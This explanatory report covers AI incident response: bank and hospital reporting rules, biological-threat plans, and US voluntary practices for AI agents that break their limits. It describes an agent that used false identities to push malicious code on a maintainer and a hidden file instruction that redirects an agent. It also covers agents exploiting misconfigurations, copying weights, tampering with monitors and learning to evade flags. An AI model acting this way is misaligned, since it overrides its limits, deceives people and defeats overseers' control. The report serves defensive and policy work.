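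Bank B may have to report eventually. If it discovers the fraud three weeks later, it could well pass both the cost and duration thresholds, and its 24 hours to report would start then. Bank A passes its second threshold shortly after noon at the latest, when screening has been down for two hours. If it classes the incident as major at that point, its first notice is due shortly after four, by which time the supplier has fixed the model.

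If every bank stayed just below the reporting thresholds, the authorities might receive no reports. The regulation combines small incidents that have the same cause and recur within six months, but only within one firm. The rules don't require anyone to add up losses across banks, even if a hundred banks have losses on the same afternoon.

DORA doesn't require the AI company to report to financial supervisors, though in some cases a supplier may file one combined report for its customers. American banks have 36 hours to tell their regulator about an incident that materially disrupts their business. Their service providers must warn them as soon as possible about a disruption likely to last four hours or more. It is unclear whether that rule covers a company that only supplies a model.

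The hospitals use the same model to draft medication lists for patients going home. In the EU, the NIS2 Directive requires many of them to send an early warning within 24 hours if the incident causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable harm. An American hospital generally has no duty to report a software failure in itself. If a patient dies and the tool counts as a medical device, the hospital must report the death to the Food and Drug Administration within ten working days, but a general-purpose model that drafts text may well not count as a medical device. The US reporting rule for critical infrastructure is not yet final.

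By Tuesday evening, a financial supervisor may have a few reports about delayed payments, and a health or cyber authority may have one about wrong doses. In the EU, the national cyber authorities are the most likely to receive both kinds of report. In the United States, CISA could call the Treasury and the health department together, and in Britain ministers could meet in COBR, as officials did during the CrowdStrike outage. All of them could respond well once they knew that the cases had a common cause. But no published plan assigns anyone to look for that cause while the model still appears to work, so the supplier or a journalist would probably be the one to find the link.

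None of these plans sets out who gets help first. If hundreds of customers switched to a rival supplier's model in the same hour, that supplier might not have enough computing capacity for all of them. Power companies commonly restore hospitals before shops, but AI suppliers have no comparable public rule, so a bank with a better contract could be served before an emergency department.

A modest fix would be to require the supplier of a widely used model to warn all its customers, and one named authority, as soon as it suspects that the model's answers are wrong. Only the supplier can see the pattern of errors across all its customers, and after a false alarm they would only have done some extra checking.

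### Outages in 2025 and 2026

No authority appears to have announced activating a sector plan in 2025 or 2026 because of an outage caused by AI or at an AI supplier. Two outages were possible triggers, but neither seems to have stopped a bank or a hospital from working. In June 2025, ChatGPT failed for many users for more than ten hours after a routine server update went wrong. In February 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that an Amazon coding agent had deleted and rebuilt a working environment in December 2025, interrupting a cost-tracking service in part of China for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee for giving the agent too much access.

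The cloud failures of autumn 2026 did more harm to finance. Reuters reported that a Google Cloud outage in October affected several European firms for hours and that a Microsoft outage in November lasted a full day. It didn't attribute either to AI. The outages probably led to several DORA reports, since two hours of downtime in a critical service is enough to pass one of the thresholds for reporting.

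The EU's figures for 2026 should appear next year, but it may be hard to tell from them how many incidents began with an AI model. The form lists five broad root causes (malicious action, process failure, system failure, human error and external event) and has no entry for AI.

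## Do biological and chemical response plans allow for attackers helped by AI?

Health authorities have to plan for people who spread disease or poison on purpose, and AI might help some of them succeed. The main response plans cover this possibility only briefly. This gap hardly matters once people are ill, because doctors treat an infection the same way whoever caused it, but it matters more in the weeks before, when an AI developer or a DNA supplier may be the only one who has noticed a warning sign.

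### How the American biological plan begins

The main American document is FEMA's *Biological Incident Annex to the Response and Recovery Federal Interagency Operational Plan* (2023), which covers natural outbreaks, accidents and attacks. State and local health departments handle most outbreaks on their own. The assistant secretary for preparedness at the Department of Health and Human Services decides when several federal agencies need to work together. Possible reasons include a very rare disease, the same illness appearing at once in places far apart, or a positive result from BioWatch, a network of air samplers in American cities.

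The plan takes effect when the health department asks other agencies to start coordinating, which requires no formal declaration. The department's notice summarises the incident, lists the agencies it wants involved and schedules the first calls. The health secretary can declare a public health emergency, which releases money and relaxes some rules, and the president can declare a national emergency or a disaster. But agencies have managed most biological incidents without a disaster declaration.

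A branch plan covers attacks. The health department still leads the medical response, while the FBI leads the investigation and decides whether a threat is credible. Officials treat a possible terrorist attack as a real one until the Attorney General, acting through the FBI director, determines otherwise. Federal agencies hold a call within two hours of a confirmed BioWatch result. Detectives and epidemiologists may investigate together, since both can use information about a patient's movements.

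FEMA does not mention AI when describing the threat, but writes that "advances in technology and scientific knowledge can decrease the barrier of entry". It also tells responders to find out early whether the pathogen is engineered. Its companion guide, *Key Planning Factors and Considerations* (2024), deliberately avoids specific scenarios and offers advice for many types of biological incident.

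This approach makes sense because responders have to start from what they can detect, which is a pathogen or sick people. According to FEMA, a deliberate release may look just like a natural outbreak, and it can take hours to identify the pathogen and days to map the affected population. An attacker's use of AI changes which scenarios are likely but barely changes the first steps of the response.

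A more immediate weakness of the plan is its reliance on White House staff. It provides for a White House coordinator when two or more departments must work together, and for National Security Council staff who can convene agencies quickly about a new threat. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026), the White House had as many as 30 people working on biosecurity at the end of the Biden administration. Former officials said that at times under Trump, nobody there worked on it exclusively. The pandemic office lost all its staff before the administration revived it in spring 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa. The White House told the newspaper that its commitment to AI and biological safety was "clear and ongoing".

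The White House's *National Biodefense Strategy and Implementation Plan* (2022) sets aims for natural, accidental and deliberate incidents. It appears to have no successor, and the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* (2026) was still urging Trump in September to update the national strategies. Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that in July the administration issued a policy on risky life-science research that calls for monitoring AI dangers. That policy governs laboratories rather than emergencies. LegiList's *Strategy for Public Health Preparedness and Response to Artificial Intelligence Threats* describes a bill in the 2023–24 Congress that would have required the health department to write a preparedness strategy for the misuse of AI.

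### Chemical incidents

FEMA published its *Oil/Chemical Incident Annex* in 2020, before ChatGPT was released. The annex covers spills, large fires, explosions and terrorism, and divides the work into phases before the incident, during the response and during recovery. Agencies handle the oil or chemical release itself under the National Contingency Plan, which the Congressional Research Service's *Oil and Chemical Spills* describes as the operational plan for that part of a larger emergency. A federal coordinator, usually from the Environmental Protection Agency inland or the Coast Guard on the coast, directs the federal work at the scene. The president can put FEMA in the lead by declaring a disaster, but FEMA notes that this has happened in very few chemical incidents.

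People exposed to a dangerous chemical often fall ill within minutes or hours. Local fire crews have usually moved people away and started to identify the substance before a federal official joins a call. An attacker's use of AI would change the response even less than it would in an outbreak, and advance warning would help more.

Toxins that come from living things don't fit neatly into either the biological or the chemical plan. In 2023 FEMA put off covering the medical response to these toxins until a later supplement, its *Biologically Derived Toxins Addendum to the Biological Incident Annex* (2025).

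### Britain and the European Union

British officials have written more about AI, though mostly outside their response plans. According to the Center for Global Development, the country's biological security strategy did not mention AI in 2018 but did in 2023. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy* (2026), a progress report from July, warns that AI and cheap DNA synthesis give more people access to the skills for high-risk research. The government is considering legislation to reduce the risks of "AI-enabled biological capabilities". But none of the commitments in the report's chapter on responding to an incident mentions AI.

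That chapter commits the government to ready-made plans for each of the five main routes by which disease spreads. A plan for an airborne disease would apply whether the pathogen came from a bat or a laboratory. The health department would lead the response to a natural outbreak and the Home Office the response to a terrorist attack, with ministers meeting in COBR if the emergency were large enough. This division makes sense in principle, but it could cause trouble in the days when nobody knows whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. King's College London similarly complains that the government says little about how its many agencies would carry out the strategy together.

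The EU's arrangements rest on a 2022 regulation on serious cross-border threats to health, which covers biological and chemical threats and those of unknown origin. A member state must alert the others within 24 hours of learning of such a threat. National officials then coordinate through the Health Security Committee, and the European Commission can recognise an EU-wide public health emergency after taking expert advice. The regulation does mention AI, but as a tool for analysing disease surveillance data.

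### How much does AI help an attacker?

The best evidence on beginners comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., February 2026), a randomised trial run in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of tasks that stood in for the work of producing a virus. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the leading AI models of the time.

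Only about four people with AI (5.2 per cent) and five without it (6.6 per cent) finished the core tasks. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range from 0.74 to 2.62.

This is good evidence that mid-2025 chatbots didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists. But the range is so wide that chatbots could still have doubled success on a single task, and the trial didn't cover trained biologists or later models. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

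The research organisations SecureBio and RAND later analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so the novices were held back by more than a lack of hands-on skill. The analysis appears in Homeland Security Newswire's reading list, *Our Picks*. Newer models might well give better advice, which would remove one of the obstacles that kept the success rate low.

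Most developers' tests measure knowledge or planning rather than laboratory work. In a small trial Anthropic ran in 2025, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent on average, against 25 per cent for those who had only the internet. A model can evidently improve a document much more easily than it can improve a beginner's laboratory work.

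The companies use such tests to decide whether a model has reached a danger threshold. OpenAI's "high" level in biology means capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI's researchers judged in summer 2025 that they were close to that level. In June 2026 Anthropic published test results for Claude Mythos 5 in a document called a system card. It wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons.

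These findings come from the companies that sell the models, and where a company sets a threshold depends partly on how cautious it wants to be. The findings also describe what a model could do without its safeguards, while ordinary customers get the model with safeguards in place. But those safeguards are imperfect, and OpenAI said in July 2026 that leading Chinese models, which anyone can download, lack comparable protections. OpenAI competes with the developers of those models, so an independent test would be more persuasive.

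The trial and the system card are compatible, because the trial is about novices and the system card is about groups with money and expertise. On present evidence, planners have more reason to prepare for a capable group that AI makes faster or more inventive than for many amateurs with working weapons. Scientists disagree about how soon either might appear. Crystal Grant of the Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, told the newspaper that the worst fears "are a ways out" and that governments have time to prepare.

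### Which planning assumptions could fail?

More attackers would strain the FBI first, because it leads every credibility assessment. The rule that officials treat a possible attack as real works well while threats are rare, but with AI, writing a convincing hoax is much easier than building a weapon. Twenty believable threats in a week would tie up the same few specialists even if nobody could carry any of them out. The results of the novice trial suggest that this problem would come before a wave of real attacks.

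FEMA already plans for attacks at several sites, which may be at different stages, and for first patients who may turn up far from the place of release. It is less prepared to ration supplies, a problem that also arose during Covid-19. FEMA notes that the federal government can't replace the private hospitals that provide most American health care. The table of contents marks the process for allocating scarce public health resources as a placeholder, and a list of unresolved policy issues includes who gets protective equipment and medicines first.

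An unfamiliar agent would be the most serious problem, because the government stockpiles medicines against specific, known threats. For other pathogens, FEMA assumes that developing and delivering a treatment or vaccine may take months to years. The G7 countries have endorsed a goal of having a vaccine in 100 days, but Coller objects in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats* that they had natural outbreaks in mind. A designed pathogen might already have spread around the world by day 100.

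Research gives limited support to the worry that AI could help attackers make biological or chemical weapons. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design hundreds of virus genomes, 16 of which produced working viruses. These viruses infect bacteria and can't infect people. In October 2025, Microsoft researchers reported that AI-designed versions of thousands of toxins had escaped existing detection systems, and that the researchers had patched the gaps. The toxins existed only as digital designs. Making and spreading a weapon still takes physical work, which experts regard as a major obstacle, although companies are trying to automate laboratories.

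AI may also shorten the warning of an attack, though officials may have little warning even without it. FEMA acknowledges that they may detect an outbreak only when it is well under way. AI is more likely to shorten the period before the attack, when a group's need for accomplices, expert advice and time gives the police chances to notice it. A group that asks a chatbot instead of a microbiologist avoids someone who might report it, but leaves a record with the company that runs the model.

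### Where a developer's warning could enter

A company could hold three kinds of early warning, and each fits the American plan differently.

| Warning | Who could act on it | What the plan provides |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse alert: a user seeks help with a weapon | FBI | The private sector counts as a source of threat information, but AI developers are not on the list of key information channels |
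| Flagged order: a customer tries to buy suspicious synthetic DNA | FBI, which federal health guidance advises suppliers to contact | It can enter as a threat report, but it has no channel of its own on the list |
| Capability finding: a new model passes a danger threshold | White House and agencies, through briefings | No specific attacker or place to investigate, so no obvious step follows |

Suppose an AI developer closes an account after its owner has spent weeks asking about a dangerous pathogen. If the company calls the FBI, the bureau can assess whether the threat is credible. The branch plan has phases for an "elevated threat" and a "credible threat", so officials can act before patients appear. The health department could check the national stockpile, ask states about their own supplies and start talking with other agencies. These steps would waste little effort if the alarm is false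 and could save days if it is real.

The difficulty is getting a suspicious conversation with an AI reported and recognized as a threat. Notification laws outside these plans determine whether the developer has to report it. One strange conversation is also weak evidence, since students, novelists and vaccine researchers ask odd questions too. If a DNA supplier had refused an order from the same person, the two reports together would be much stronger evidence, but someone at the FBI would have to receive both and connect them.

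Few people are well placed to do that. A workshop report from the Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, describes a "near absence of human capital" where government and industry meet on biosecurity. Secrecy is another obstacle. FEMA tells officials to prepare an unclassified version of threat information for first responders. A developer's logs would need similar treatment, because a hospital should learn what to look for without receiving the attacker's instructions.

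Governments have been slow to settle the rules for DNA orders. Trump ordered a revised screening policy by August 2025, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that it still had not appeared a year later. The US government has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which drew "tempered praise" from experts, according to the summary in Homeland Security Newswire. A Senate bill from Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar would require suppliers to screen orders, Coller writes. Britain has screening guidance, and its government plans to decide whether to make it law.

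US officials have learned of capability findings through meetings. OpenAI hosted more than 50 government experts in July 2025, and a person familiar with later briefings told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the company had met with the White House and half a dozen agencies. Such meetings can improve preparation, but the biological annex has no instructions for officials who learn that a model has crossed a threshold.

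### Exercises without an AI attacker

Exercise Pegasus was the largest pandemic exercise in British history. Thousands of people, from first responders to ministers, took part over three main days. They faced a new virus from a fictional island and worked through its emergence, containment and mitigation. The designers kept the disease secret beforehand so that participants would react much as they would in a real crisis. The government plans to publish the findings in winter 2026.

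The scenario, as the government describes it, involves no AI and no attacker. It tested a respiratory response plan for health and social care, which is valuable whatever the source of a disease. But nobody had to decide how to respond to a warning from a company before anyone fell ill.

No government appears to have published the results of an exercise in which attackers used AI to prepare a biological or chemical weapon. British specialists in microbial forensics, who try to trace where a pathogen came from, plan a tabletop exercise on a deliberate release. Its organisers could easily include AI-assisted preparation by starting the scenario a week before the first patient, with an alert from an AI developer and a refused DNA order.

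### Better general defences or triggers for AI?

Coller wants Congress to fund a permanent version of Operation Warp Speed, the programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into production in 2020. He supports DNA screening but points out that one failure would be enough to let an attacker through. Others hope that strong defences would also discourage attackers, an idea reflected in the title of *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026). This Harvard report has chapters on detection, attribution and response, and also covers preventing the misuse of AI models. Britain is putting £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more. The lab will work first on early detection and on faster vaccines and treatments, according to the government's announcement, carried by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer in *Great Britain*.

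General defences are useful even if fears about AI prove exaggerated, because natural outbreaks will continue. They also work against an attacker who used a downloaded model and left no record with any company. But most of them help only once a pathogen is spreading.

In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* (2026), Panjabi argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. RAND and the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense combine the approaches. RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026) presents a layered strategy, and the Commission's *An Update to The Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) asks for investment in AI-assisted surveillance and medicines as well as model evaluations and safeguards.

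If every threshold finding triggered an emergency response, officials would soon ignore the findings, because developers release new models every few months. Companies also set their own thresholds, so a government that relied on those thresholds would be letting companies decide when to act.

As with severity ratings, weak evidence can justify small steps but not disruptive ones. A capability finding should lead health officials to review their stockpiles and planning scenarios, but not to take emergency measures. A credible misuse alert should reach a named FBI desk the same day, and the health department should become involved if the same person also places a DNA order that is flagged. FEMA could add this to the existing pre-incident phases in a page or two, and the medical steps that follow an outbreak would not need to change.

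## What should a developer do when its own AI agent breaks its limits?

A developer should stop the agent, keep the evidence, repair the containment before restarting anything, and tell the people affected. These steps are the core of the ten voluntary practices in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published on 16 October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies are most concerned about agents that work on long tasks with little human supervision, and CISA is particularly concerned about unreleased ones with reduced safeguards. Companies that only use such agents may apply the practices too.

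### Source and target

In an "SI control incident", one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set to define the task or keep people in charge. It counts whether it happens in development, testing or use, and whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A *near miss* is an event that fell short of a control incident but carried a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of becoming one.

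The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which the AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, though one event can be both. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident covers events that target a computer system or its information.

| Event | Cybersecurity incident | Control incident |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model | Yes | No |
| An agent breaks into another company's server without instructions | Yes | Yes |
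| An agent makes a payment or moves machinery without permission | Not necessarily | Yes |

The last row is less clear than it looks, because an unauthorised payment could well breach a company's acceptable-use policy, and the legal definition also covers such breaches.

After an ordinary break-in, investigators find out how the intruder got into the damaged system and close the hole. After a control incident, they also have to examine the developer's own model and every other running copy of it, because another copy may later do the same thing.

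"Significant" and "implicit" leave a lot to the operator's judgment. If nobody told an agent to leave strangers alone, the operator can say either that the limit was obvious or that there was no limit. A company that would rather not report has a reason to say there was none.

### Before anything goes wrong

Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes a British government test in July 2026 in which an agent working on a security challenge tried to put malicious code into a real open-source project. The agent used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Suppose the same thing happens when a company tests its own unreleased agent after telling it to work only on a practice copy of the software.

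This is a control incident because the agent contacted a real person against its instructions, even though the code never got in. If a network filter had stopped the first message, "near miss" would probably be more accurate.

Under the first two practices, the company should have done most of its work before the test. The agencies advise developers to:

- give each agent only the access its task requires, and written instructions that state what is off limits;
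- allow network traffic only to approved addresses, through a gateway that staff monitor;
- use infrastructure once and then discard it, where possible;
- find and restrict the ways an agent could keep running out of sight, above all by copying the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model);
- build a fast way to block or terminate agents, and a policy that links defined scenarios to automatic responses.

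NIST, NSA and CISA tell developers to design all this assuming that agents will "frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That is sensible, since many of these tests measure how good the agents are at hacking. In the example, the practice copy didn't need to connect to the real project, so a list of approved addresses that left out the project's would probably have prevented the incident.

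Second, companies should run drills, bring in independent auditors and evaluators, and open a channel for outsiders to report trouble. The maintainer in the example couldn't have used it, because he had no way of knowing that his insistent correspondents were one AI agent, or whose it was. Such a channel would help more when an agent leaves traces that point to its developer.

Companies should also score the severity of incidents and near misses. The agencies list severity scoring as future work, so for now each developer has to write its own scale, and two developers could rate the same event quite differently.

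### Watching the agent and the monitors

To detect a breach, the company first defines what each agent may do and where. It then monitors four layers: the model, the *harness* (the software that connects the model to its tools), the host computer and the network. The records should include the agent's reasoning as well as its actions, according to the National Law Review. The agencies also suggest "canaries", decoys that raise an alarm when an agent goes somewhere it shouldn't.

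The fourth practice, protecting the monitoring itself, is less familiar from ordinary security work. Developers should keep agents away from the monitoring systems and their logs, attack their own monitors to test them, and treat whatever an agent writes as a possible attack on the monitor that reads it. The monitor is often another AI model, so text can mislead it.

In the example, the network layer is the most likely to catch the problem, because the messages had to leave the company. A canary on a neighbouring server would not have caught it.

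### Shutdown and evidence

When an alert shows that an agent has broken its limits, the company should automatically shut down that run and pause similar agents. Staff should then revoke every credential the agent obtained, rebuild the environments it compromised and remove anything it left behind to regain access. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also apply when a monitor fails or shows signs of tampering. The company would then stop an agent it can't monitor, even if nobody has caught the agent doing anything wrong.

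Besides ordinary server logs, the developer should keep the model's weights and intermediate versions from training, the test environment, and a record of the actions that the controls rejected. Time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs should let investigators reconstruct each step. People should verify the key facts, and a model from a different family should cross-check them, presumably because a related model might share the agent's faults.

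Preserving evidence is the fifth practice and shutdown the sixth, but a developer shouldn't treat the numbers as a sequence. If the logs are saved automatically, as they should be, the company can stop the agent at once and lose very little evidence. A small exception is the false accounts in the example, which staff should suspend but not delete because the maintainer may want to check what else was sent from them and to whom.

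### Who may restart it

Before running the agents again, the company rebuilds them from versions it has verified and fixes the weakness the agents exploited. It checks that the monitors, the approved list and the shutdown mechanism all work. It should confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the recorded steps against them. For the malicious code, this would mean sending the same messages in a closed copy of the test and checking whether the gateway blocks them.

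The agencies advise companies to begin or resume a training run, evaluation or deployment only after a structured assessment, which can cover several runs, and only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk. The company records the decision and the risk it has accepted, and writes a report on the incident.

Nobody outside the company has to agree. Executives are a reasonable choice to make the decision because they know the system best and will answer for the result, but each idle week also costs them the most. It would be useful to add an independent evaluator's written opinion to the file. This would be a small step, since the agencies already recommend outside auditors for assessing controls.

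When an incident happens during training, recovery should also avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect, which the agencies call "training-safe recovery". Developers train agents partly by rewarding success, so if the agent had been rewarded for getting its code accepted, further training could make it break its limits more often. Penalising whatever the monitor flags is also risky, because the model may learn to avoid being flagged while still breaking its limits.

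### What goes to which agency

What a developer should send depends on the recipient, as the National Law Review explains.

| Recipient | What the developer sends | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Affected parties, including those whose systems the agent only passed through | Notice, then timelines and transcripts for their responders | Voluntary, unless a law or contract requires it |
| CISA and law enforcement | Cybersecurity incident reports | Where the law requires it |
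| NIST's AI centre (CAISSI) and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center | Control incidents and near misses, with the unsanctioned actions and an explanation for them | Voluntary, after any compulsory report |
| The public | Details of the incident, as early as feasible | Where appropriate or required |

The company in the example should tell the maintainer who was really writing to him and send him the transcripts. It may not have to file anything with CISA, because the agent didn't break into any system and the code never ran. That would leave the two centres as the only federal recipients, and the company could lawfully choose not to report to them unless some other rule applied. Other developers could still learn a good deal from such a report, because an agent that invents people to win an argument would worry any laboratory.

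### The same message, planted by an attacker

Now suppose the agent had stayed within its limits until it opened a file in which a criminal had hidden instructions. These directed any AI reading them to submit the malicious code and write to the maintainer under false names. The maintainer would receive exactly the same messages.

If the agent was following a planted instruction, the event is not a control incident, because the guidance treats the agent as instructed. The same applies to a model with a deliberately built back door. CISA's 2025 playbook, which includes a request for the text of the hostile prompt, is a much better fit for a planted instruction.

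Most of the work in the first hour stays the same. The company still stops the agent, revokes its credentials, saves the logs and warns the maintainer. After that, staff search for other agents that have read the file, and the police can look for whoever wrote the text in it. Before restarting its agents, the company has to stop them from obeying text they find in files, rather than find out why an agent exceeded its task unprompted, as in the original case.

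Mixed cases are harder. A planted instruction might tell the agent only to submit the code, and the agent might then invent the false identities on its own. NIST, NSA and CISA write only that instructed actions are not "the primary cause" of a control incident, which seems to leave room for treating the invention of the identities as a control incident. A company would do best to report both actions.

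### What 400 people told NIST

The practices build on NIST's workshop of 14 May 2026. In the abstract of his talk there, Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote that organisations are deploying AI faster than they update their response plans for it (NIST, 2026). He leads a team that responds to customers' incidents, so he is well placed to know, although his employer also sells security services.

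NIST published the findings on 2 November as Internal Report 8621. Participants had found gaps in most parts of the work, ExecutiveGov reports:

- Ordinary monitoring of networks and accounts may miss a prompt injection, a change in a model's behaviour or an agent's unauthorised action. Participants wanted records of the model's reasoning as well.
- Organisations have weak control over the accounts and permissions that agents use. Better control would let responders contain an agent by withdrawing its permissions.
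- Many lack a detailed record of which models, agents, data sources and suppliers they depend on.
- Contracts with AI suppliers need clearer terms on who must notify whom after an incident.
- There is no common format for describing an incident, and people use the same terms differently.

A count of real incidents might change the order of priorities. But the item on contracts is easy to act on, and a hospital or bank could do so at its next contract renewal without waiting for NIST.

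NIST's main plan is to revise SP 800-61, its standard guide to incident response. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering two parts. Part A would cover cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems. A "possible" Part B would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. Part B would fill the larger gap in the current guide, but it is less certain than Part A.

At the workshop, Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, described a problem with the scope. The working definition that NIST shares with CISA's playbook fits attacks on AI systems, but criminals can also use AI to write more convincing messages.

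Other plans include a permanent community of specialists to exchange lessons, and possibly changes to SP 800-92, NIST's guide to managing logs. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the report, gives no date for any of these plans. The last revision of SP 800-61 came 13 years after the one before it. NIST will have to move much faster this time if the new edition is to cover agents still in use when it is published.

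### Is a voluntary list enough?

The agencies say the document isn't legal or compliance guidance, but Frances Green, a lawyer writing in the National Law Review, thinks its practices are likely to become the benchmark for whether a company designed and deployed its AI with reasonable care. She also expects its new definitions to appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. Green has a stake in the matter, since she contributes to a task force of NIST's AI Consortium and her firm advises companies on such matters. Her prediction is still plausible, because judges and insurers have few other official texts to consult. But such a benchmark mainly helps after someone has suffered a loss and sued, and a lawsuit is unlikely over the afternoon that the maintainer in the example lost.

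Voluntary guidance also came quickly, five months after the workshop. Members of the consortium's group on agent monitoring and containment commented on it, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Their comments probably made the practices more workable, and may have made them less demanding.

The sharpest complaint concerns the victims and comes from the TechRadar contributor who found that none of the outside parties was training or evaluating agents. He co-founded Mitiga, a security vendor, so he has a commercial interest in persuading companies that they need more protection. He objects that the four monitoring layers leave out identity, meaning the accounts, tokens and permissions an agent uses to act on other people's systems. Victims hold the records of these themselves, and the agent can't rewrite them. He advises companies to keep the records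 longer and to treat an agent's report of its own actions as a claim rather than evidence.

The agencies have a partial answer. They tell developers to limit agents' access and revoke credentials, and they cite a separate NIST and CISA report on protecting identity tokens. They also want developers to notify affected parties and share transcripts with them. A company that finds an intruder in its network can follow the ordinary incident guide, even if the intruder turns out to be an AI agent.

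His argument about delay is stronger. Some developers took months to notify victims or confirm incidents in 2026, and the practices appear to set no deadline in hours for notifying a victim. Such delays make his advice on keeping logs sound, because a company that deletes its records after 30 days will have nothing left to check if it is alerted to an incident on day 84.

The definition can also cause trouble during an incident. Staff may not know for days whether an agent acted without instructions or obeyed a planted one, and rerunning the agent may not settle it. *Eurasia Review* notes that different causes may need different investigations even when the visible results look similar. The urgent steps don't depend on the answer, because a developer can shut the agent down first and search the saved inputs for a planted instruction afterwards. The distinction matters more for reporting,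 since a company could delay telling anyone until it is certain of the cause. Before it knows the cause, it could send a provisional report with the facts proposed in *Eurasia Review* for a common record of near misses: the assignment, the boundary the agent crossed, the evidence, the containment and the effects.

The most serious gap in the practices is what to do if the shutdown fails. Nearly everything in them assumes that the developer can still reach its agent. If a copy of the model were running on someone else's server, switching off the developer's own machines wouldn't stop it. The developer would need help from the server's owner, the hosting company or the police, possibly in another country and within hours. The practices tell the developer to notify the government, but they appear to contain no federal plan for what happens next. NIST isn't a regulator, and its AI centre can't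 order a hosting company to disconnect a customer.

The agencies set out to write guidance for companies, not a national plan. The federal cyber plan could apply once the agent broke into other systems, although the event might rank low on the plan's severity scale until the damage grew. NIST's future work includes clarifying the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users, but the government is not on that list. A short addition could at least name the federal duty officer a developer should call when it can't stop its own agent, and the agency that takes charge after the call.

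## When must a developer tell the government, and whom?

Companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, must already report certain incidents to the authorities in the European Union and California. From 1 January 2027 they must also report them in New York and Illinois. The US federal government has no comparable rule for AI and relies on the voluntary practices of October 2026. The three state laws mostly apply only after an incident has killed or injured somebody, so a developer that can't stop its AI agent may not have to report this until the agent does serious harm.

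### Deadlines, recipients and fines

California acted first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed on 6 July with SB 315 (Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026)).

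In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025). Signing the code is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as adequate for showing compliance with the Act, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The table lists the EU fine from the Act as adopted in 2024.

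| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | "Serious incident" involving the model | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation |
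| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition as California | 72 hours after the company determines, or has reason to believe, that an incident occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 1 January 2027) | Same definition | 72 hours after the company has reason to believe it | The state emergency management agency and the Attorney General | As in New York |

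All three states also require a developer to notify the appropriate police or public safety authority for the incident within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

The states can fine only "large" developers, which have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report but face no fine for ignoring it. Even for a company just above the threshold, California's maximum fine is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. Only the EU's fine is large enough to be a serious financial concern, though a company caught hiding a death would face worse consequences than any of these fines.

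New York's deadline was a late change. Governor Hochul had proposed following California by giving developers 15 days to report and requiring a report only once an incident had definitely happened. Legislators negotiated the shorter deadline and the lower standard of "reasonable belief", according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025).

The lower standard may matter more than the shorter deadline. Suppose that in 2027 a developer's agents escape from a test, wipe a hospital's medication records and cause a patient's death. On 1 March the developer's staff find logs that make this likely, and on 11 March they confirm it. The developer should report to New York and Illinois by 4 March. It should report to the EU's AI Office by 6 March, because the code sets a five-day limit for cyberattacks and a reasonable suspicion is enough to start the five days. In California, the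 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. If that means the day of confirmation, the report is due on 26 March, 22 days after New York's. Under that reading, a company that investigates slowly gets more time to report, which is the wrong incentive.

### Most of the definitions require harm first

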